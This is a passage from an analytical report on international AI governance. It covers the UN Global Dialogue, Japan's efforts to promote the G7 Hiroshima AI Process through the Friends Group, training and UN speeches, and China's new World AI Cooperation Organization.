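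A more specific proposal from Geneva was a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would link existing governance initiatives. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that it could strengthen the collective position of countries that depend on AI made elsewhere and improve technical interoperability, but could not counter US and Chinese dominance. The Hiroshima Process would be an obvious candidate to include. No one has yet decided which initiatives would take part or what they would have to do.

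### Criticisms and replies

*Dialogue as Governance*, by three legal scholars (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), argued that the participants lacked a shared understanding of the problems. It compared their written statements and found that the one from the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not refer to human rights, dignity or freedom. Japan's and Türkiye's statements did not mention human rights either, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to international human rights law. Japan and the EU had both endorsed the Hiroshima documents, which do refer to human rights, so Japan's omission from one short statement is weak evidence of a real disagreement between them. The paper is more persuasive on the developing countries' priorities, concluding that access to AI technology was the one recurring theme that could lead to actual commitments.

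They also found little in the statements about a forum that could prevent AI from endangering peace and security. This is partly because governments had excluded military AI from the Dialogue a year earlier, though delegates could still have discussed dangerous civilian systems.

Civil society groups praised the Co-Chairs' "careful stewardship" in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*. But they also asked for the summary to include prohibitions, such as on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that increases chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. None of the Co-Chairs' four areas of convergence contains a prohibition. The groups also asked the next Co-Chairs to consult at the Internet Governance Forum, which Japan had suggested as a host.

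The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) offers a partial defence. Its author, Joris de Mooij, compares the Dialogue with the Hiroshima Process, the OECD's work and the AI summits, and argues that the UN's advantage is that it brings all countries together on formally equal terms. He concedes that this makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. If the first meeting had pushed for prohibitions, it might well have lost some of the governments whose presence was its main achievement. That excuse will be less convincing at the second meeting, because the next Co-Chairs have to produce an agreement.

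### The timetable for 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed its Co-Chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea.

Resolution 79/325 requires the Co-Chairs to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The fourth revised draft was more ambitious and called for governments to negotiate a declaration that companies and other stakeholders could also endorse. The adopted text replaced negotiations with consultations and dropped the declaration. It still requires the Co-Chairs to take contributions from other stakeholders into account, so the OECD or companies that follow the Hiroshima Code could submit material.

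The common understandings will contribute to the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, which the Center on International Cooperation expects in September 2027. At that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. The Panel's members are appointed until February 2029, so governments could change its mandate while those members are still serving.

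## How Japan and the G7 promote the Hiroshima framework beyond the G7

UN member states did not mention the Hiroshima framework when they set the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue, so any influence it has outside the G7 depends on persuasion. Japan does most of this by recruiting supporting countries and organisations, offering training and promoting the framework in speeches at the UN. The other G7 governments have helped mainly by endorsing it in joint texts.

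### The Kyoto consultation

In October 2023, Japan hosted the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto and held a session there on the Hiroshima Process. People from outside the G7 could comment but had no part in drafting the Code. The G7 leaders welcomed the finished Code about three weeks later, and only then gave the instruction to consult developing economies.

### Who has joined the Friends Group

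Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, announced the Friends Group at the OECD in Paris on 2 May 2024. Newsday reported that he said it had 49 member countries and regions. Most were OECD members, according to CFISS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*.

Joining the Friends Group commits a country to very little. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs SHIMADA's attendance at the closing ceremony* (2026) defines the group as a voluntary framework of countries that support the "spirit" of the Hiroshima Process. Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* reports that Kishida said members would work to implement the Guiding Principles and the Code. But the Code is for organisations that develop AI, and many members have few or no organisations that build advanced systems. A government can join without passing a law or persuading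 any company to answer the OECD's questionnaire.

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group grew slowly at first. Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam joined during the rest of 2024, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *News & Updates* (2025). Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt followed in 2025, bringing the total to 57 countries and the European Union by October. Another eight had joined by March 2026, and in July Japan gave the total as about 70.

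The table below shows, by UN regional group, the 57 countries named in the *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. It also shows how many countries in each group had joined at least one of the seven initiatives the Advisory Body examined, calculated from its figures for the 118 countries that had joined none.

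| UN regional group | Member states | In the Friends Group, October 2025 | Party to at least one of the seven initiatives, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 24 (83%) | 29 (100%) |
| Eastern European | 23 | 12 (52%) | 22 (96%) |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 13 (24%) | 10 (19%) |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 5 (15%) | 8 (24%) |
| African | 54 | 3 (6%) | 6 (11%) |

One column counts support for the voluntary Friends Group alone, and the other counts participation in any of seven initiatives, including the drafting of a treaty. A lower figure for the Friends Group therefore does not mean that a region has withdrawn from anything. The regional pattern is still much the same in both columns. Western countries are heavily overrepresented in the Friends Group, and Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria were its only African members.

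Asia-Pacific is the exception, probably because of Japan's efforts in South-East Asia. The group has 13 members in the region, but only ten countries there had joined any of the seven initiatives, so at least three members must have come from the 118 that had joined none. These are most likely small or middle-sized South-East Asian states such as Cambodia, Laos and Viet Nam. In Africa, the group may have added no new countries, because Kenya and Nigeria had already signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023.

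The newer members will have changed these figures somewhat. Peru and Switzerland, which were not on the October list, sent ministers to the group's March 2026 meeting, and the Philippines sent an official. Even with about 70 members, the group leaves out more than 120 of the UN's 193 member states.

Growth therefore partly addresses the complaint about representation, more fully for South-East Asia than for Africa or Latin America, but it does not change who controls the documents.

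### The Tokyo meetings and the Action Plan

The Friends Group first met in person in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025. Members presented their AI policies, heard about the new Reporting Framework and visited the electronics company NEC and a government research institute, according to *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* (2025) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The meeting's most lasting result was the Partners' Community.

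The OECD and the World Bank co-hosted the second meeting on 15 and 16 March 2026. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records 190 participants. Of the 38 partner organisations, 32 attended, but only 34 of the 66 members did, nine of them at ministerial level. Brazil came as an observer. The OECD announced a pilot of its revised questionnaire, and the World Bank announced an AI Academy to train people in the Global South.

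At the end of the meeting, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) announced its Action Plan 2026, a list of voluntary projects for the following year. Half of the plan covers AI governance and half covers putting AI to use. For example, the OECD, Japan and Thailand will lead workshops on the OECD's AI Principles and the Reporting Framework. SaferAI, a European nonprofit, offered a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from the most advanced systems.

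The most relevant project for the UN is a study of interoperability. Volunteers will compare the Hiroshima Process with their own governance frameworks, or compare two other frameworks. Japan's communications ministry, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Fayston Preparatory School lead the study. Fayston, a South Korean school, was among the first organisations to submit a report to the OECD.

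Singapore and Japan plan to extend a mapping that shows where the Hiroshima Code overlaps with the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). A company that follows the ASEAN guide could then see which of the Code's actions it already carries out and which remain. This would be the practical interoperability that G7 leaders had in mind in 2023, although regulators would not have to accept compliance with one text as proof of compliance with the other. Fayston will make a narrower comparison, between the Reporting Framework and the way schools and accreditation bodies govern AI, and it planned a working paper for 2026.

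In the plan, several companies only described what they already did. Autodesk, which makes design software, mentioned its more than 40 AI "transparency cards", and Anthropic its safety policy and its report to the OECD. The members set no common targets, so it will be hard to tell in 2027 whether the plan has worked. They said they would share the plan in coming international discussions but did not mention the Global Dialogue, which was less than four months away.

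### The Partners' Community and the UN agencies in it

The Partners' Community started with 16 organisations, most of them Japanese and American technology companies. It is meant to help member governments apply the framework and to get more companies to report. By October 2025 it had 26 members, including the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), and by March 2026 it had 38. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), from a civil society group that trains AI policy specialists, lists the United Nations University as a member. The World Bank, which belongs to the UN system but answers to its own shareholder governments, has been a partner from the start.

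These memberships are the most direct institutional link between the Hiroshima Process and the UN, but a fairly weak one. An agency can become a partner without a vote by UN member states, so its membership does not mean the UN has endorsed the Code. In the Action Plan, UNDP promised to help more than 20 countries prepare for AI and to support 14 governments in expanding access to computing in Africa, but it did not say it would use the Code or the questionnaire in these programmes. The UN University's role in the plan is to help the Asian Productivity Organization, an intergovernmental body, hold an AI summit in Tokyo.

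The World Bank's contribution is easier to connect to the Hiroshima Process. The Bank and Japan's communications ministry will run Academy courses in Japan for Friends Group members, on subjects such as infrastructure, small AI models and applications in local languages. The courses give governments a practical reason to join the group.

Partners can disagree with the G7. CAIDP, for example, welcomed the Hiroshima Process but told G7 leaders in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. It urged them to turn the principles into enforceable law and to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention.

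### Training and the pledge to Africa

Japan's largest training offer is to Africa. At the Tokyo International Conference on African Development (TICAD9) in August 2025, it announced support for training 30,000 AI professionals on the continent. Akahori (2025) repeated the pledge at the UN a month later in *Statement by H.E. Mr. AKAHORI Takeshi, Senior Deputy Minister for Foreign Affairs*, and said that Japan also uses the Hiroshima Process in training government officials.

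Akahori did not make the African training conditional on support for the Hiroshima Process. That is sensible if the aim is to narrow the skills gap, which the Advisory Body had treated as a serious obstacle for poorer countries. But it also means that training 30,000 people would not necessarily bring in any new members. The pledge is for AI professionals in general, few of whom are likely to work on governance.

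In March 2026 Japan invited AI officials from Brazil, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam for a week. They attended the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group meeting, then spent much of their time with start-ups, a drone manufacturer and a telecommunications company, according to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Visit Program to Japan for AI Policy Officials from the Global South* (2026). Commercial interest plainly plays a part, since the ministry lists the global expansion of Japanese AI business among the aims of its AI diplomacy. That diplomacy also includes cooperation agreements with India, ASEAN and the Central Asian states. Japan offers the Code together with technology and training, which these governments may value more.

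### Speeches at the UN

Japan has not always used its chances to promote the framework. *Address by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Summit of the Future*, delivered in September 2024 to the meeting that adopted the Global Digital Compact, mentions AI once, in a general sentence about digital technologies. Kishida mentioned Hiroshima only to recall what he had told other leaders there about the rule of law.

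Japanese diplomats began to promote the process regularly in 2025, starting with Mikanagi's January call for synergies with the Compact. In June, a diplomat in Geneva told the UN Human Rights Council that the G7's policy framework aligned with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (Shimizu, 2025, *The 59th Session of the Human Rights Council, Item 3*).

At the launch of the Global Dialogue on 25 September 2025, Akahori said that Japan would build on the Hiroshima Process in contributing to cooperation at the UN. In the Security Council the same day, he said that the Reporting Framework was set up "to verify the implementation status of companies" (Akahori, 2025, *Statement by Mr. AKAHORI Takeshi, Senior Deputy Minister for Foreign Affairs*). This overstated the framework's role, because the OECD does not verify what companies tell it.

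Japan made its fullest case for the framework at the UN's first Global Dialogue in July 2026. Yohei Onishi, a parliamentary vice-minister, told delegates that about 70 countries and regions had "endorsed these principles". That is a stronger description than the one Japan's ministries use, which asks for support for the "spirit" of the process. Onishi called the Dialogue a good opportunity to create synergies, but did not propose that it adopt the Code, use the company reports or give the Friends Group a role.

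Onishi also said that Japan intended to host an AI summit at the earliest opportunity, continuing the series that began at Bletchley in 2023 and reached Delhi in February 2026. *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs ONISHI's attendance at the Global Dialogue* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that he discussed the plan with ministers and officials from other countries in Geneva. Hosting would let Japan set the agenda of a forum outside the UN, as its G7 presidency did in 2023.

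The European Union has supported the framework at the UN with more reservations. In May 2026, the *EU Statement -- Global Dialogue on AI Governance* listed the Hiroshima Process with UN agencies, the Council of Europe and the AI summits as sources the Dialogue could draw on, which Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue* summarised as a call to build on existing initiatives. But the EU also wanted the Dialogue to assess honestly which of them had worked and which had duplicated effort. It said that trust "cannot rest on self-assessment or voluntary disclosure alone", and asked for shared audit methods and certification. The Reporting Framework relies entirely on voluntary disclosure, so it does not meet the EU's standard on its own.

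Two months later, at the Dialogue itself, the EU focused on the Scientific Panel, its own AI rules and risks such as harm to children, according to its *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It did not mention the Hiroshima Process by name.

### What the G7 has said since 2023

G7 ministers have mentioned the Hiroshima Process every year. At Trento in March 2024, they devoted an annex to it and asked for tools to monitor the Code. At Cernobbio in October, they discussed the pilot questionnaire, which 20 organisations from ten countries had tested. In Montréal in December 2025, they recognised the questionnaire's role in accountability and published a toolkit for smaller businesses that use AI.

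The G7 ministers were more supportive in May 2026. Their declaration commends the revised questionnaire as a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for making approaches to risk more coherent, and welcomes the Action Plan and the new members from developing countries. The United States, as a G7 member, evidently accepted this wording three months after voting against the UN's Panel. It seems to object less to a voluntary scheme run by the OECD than to a new UN body.

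G7 leaders have gradually said less about the process. They launched it in 2023 and welcomed progress on the questionnaire in 2024. At Kananaskis in 2025, they planned to use its results to "foster trust" as part of a roadmap aimed mainly at getting more businesses to adopt AI. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (June 2026) has a paragraph on advanced AI that covers finance, jobs and cybersecurity but does not mention the Hiroshima Process or the UN. The statement is about the economy, so the omission alone is weak evidence of fading interest.

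Other accounts of that summit, however, suggest that priorities had changed. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that leaders met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to discuss access to the most advanced models and threats to national security. A few days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models, and the company had shut them down worldwide. The other G7 members were suddenly worried about depending on American AI, and a code of conduct for developers does little to solve that problem.

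The UN plays a small part in the G7's plans for the framework. G7 ministers promised in December 2023 to coordinate at the UN, but in the Hiroshima Process passage of their May 2026 declaration, they look to the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI for support. The United States opposes the Panel and the Dialogue, so the G7 is unlikely to offer the framework jointly to either.

### Did the G7's wording shape the UN's?

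The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" is the best apparent sign of G7 influence. In October 2023, G7 leaders used it to describe the purpose of their Code. In March 2024, the General Assembly put it in the title of a resolution, *Seizing the Opportunities of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Systems* (resolution 78/265). In 2026, the organisers of the Global Dialogue used it for the cluster on interoperability.

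A common American source explains the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" in the G7 and UN texts better than UN borrowing from the G7 does, although the order of events is consistent with borrowing. The White House used the same three adjectives in July 2023 for voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, before the G7 had published any Hiroshima text on developers. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on the day the G7 leaders welcomed the Code, has them in its title. The United States then led the drafting of resolution 78/265. Since it helped shape both texts, it could introduce the phrase at the UN without relying on the Hiroshima Process.

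The G7 may still have helped, since its members were all used to the phrase when they co-sponsored the resolution. A UN text that repeated the Code's eleven actions or asked companies to complete the OECD's questionnaire would be better evidence of influence, but the resolution that created the Panel and the Dialogue does neither.

### China's alternative

On 16 July 2026, nine days after the first Global Dialogue ended, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). China had proposed the organisation a year earlier. The ministry describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, with headquarters in Shanghai.

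The ministry confirms that Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia signed. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), citing Reuters, also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries among the founders. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names Ethiopia and Cameroon among the African founders. By The Next Web's count, the new organisation began with more than three times as many African members as the Friends Group had in October 2025.

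It is also a more formal commitment, because its members signed an agreement to create an institution, whereas the Friends Group has only a list of supporters and a yearly plan. Its future work is less clear. President Xi Jinping presented it as part of a fairer system of global governance, but it has not yet produced anything comparable to the Code or the company reports.

Like the Hiroshima Process, the organisation is outside the UN, and the Advisory Body's worries about selective agreements apply to both. UN Secretary-General Guterres nevertheless attended the signing, which gave China some of the UN recognition that Japan has sought through its speeches.

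Some governments see no need to choose between the G7's approach and China's. Indonesia, Laos and Serbia were on the Friends Group's list in October 2025, and Brazil sent an observer to Tokyo four months before it signed in Shanghai. Japan therefore cannot assume that all of its 70 or so supporters prefer the G7's approach.
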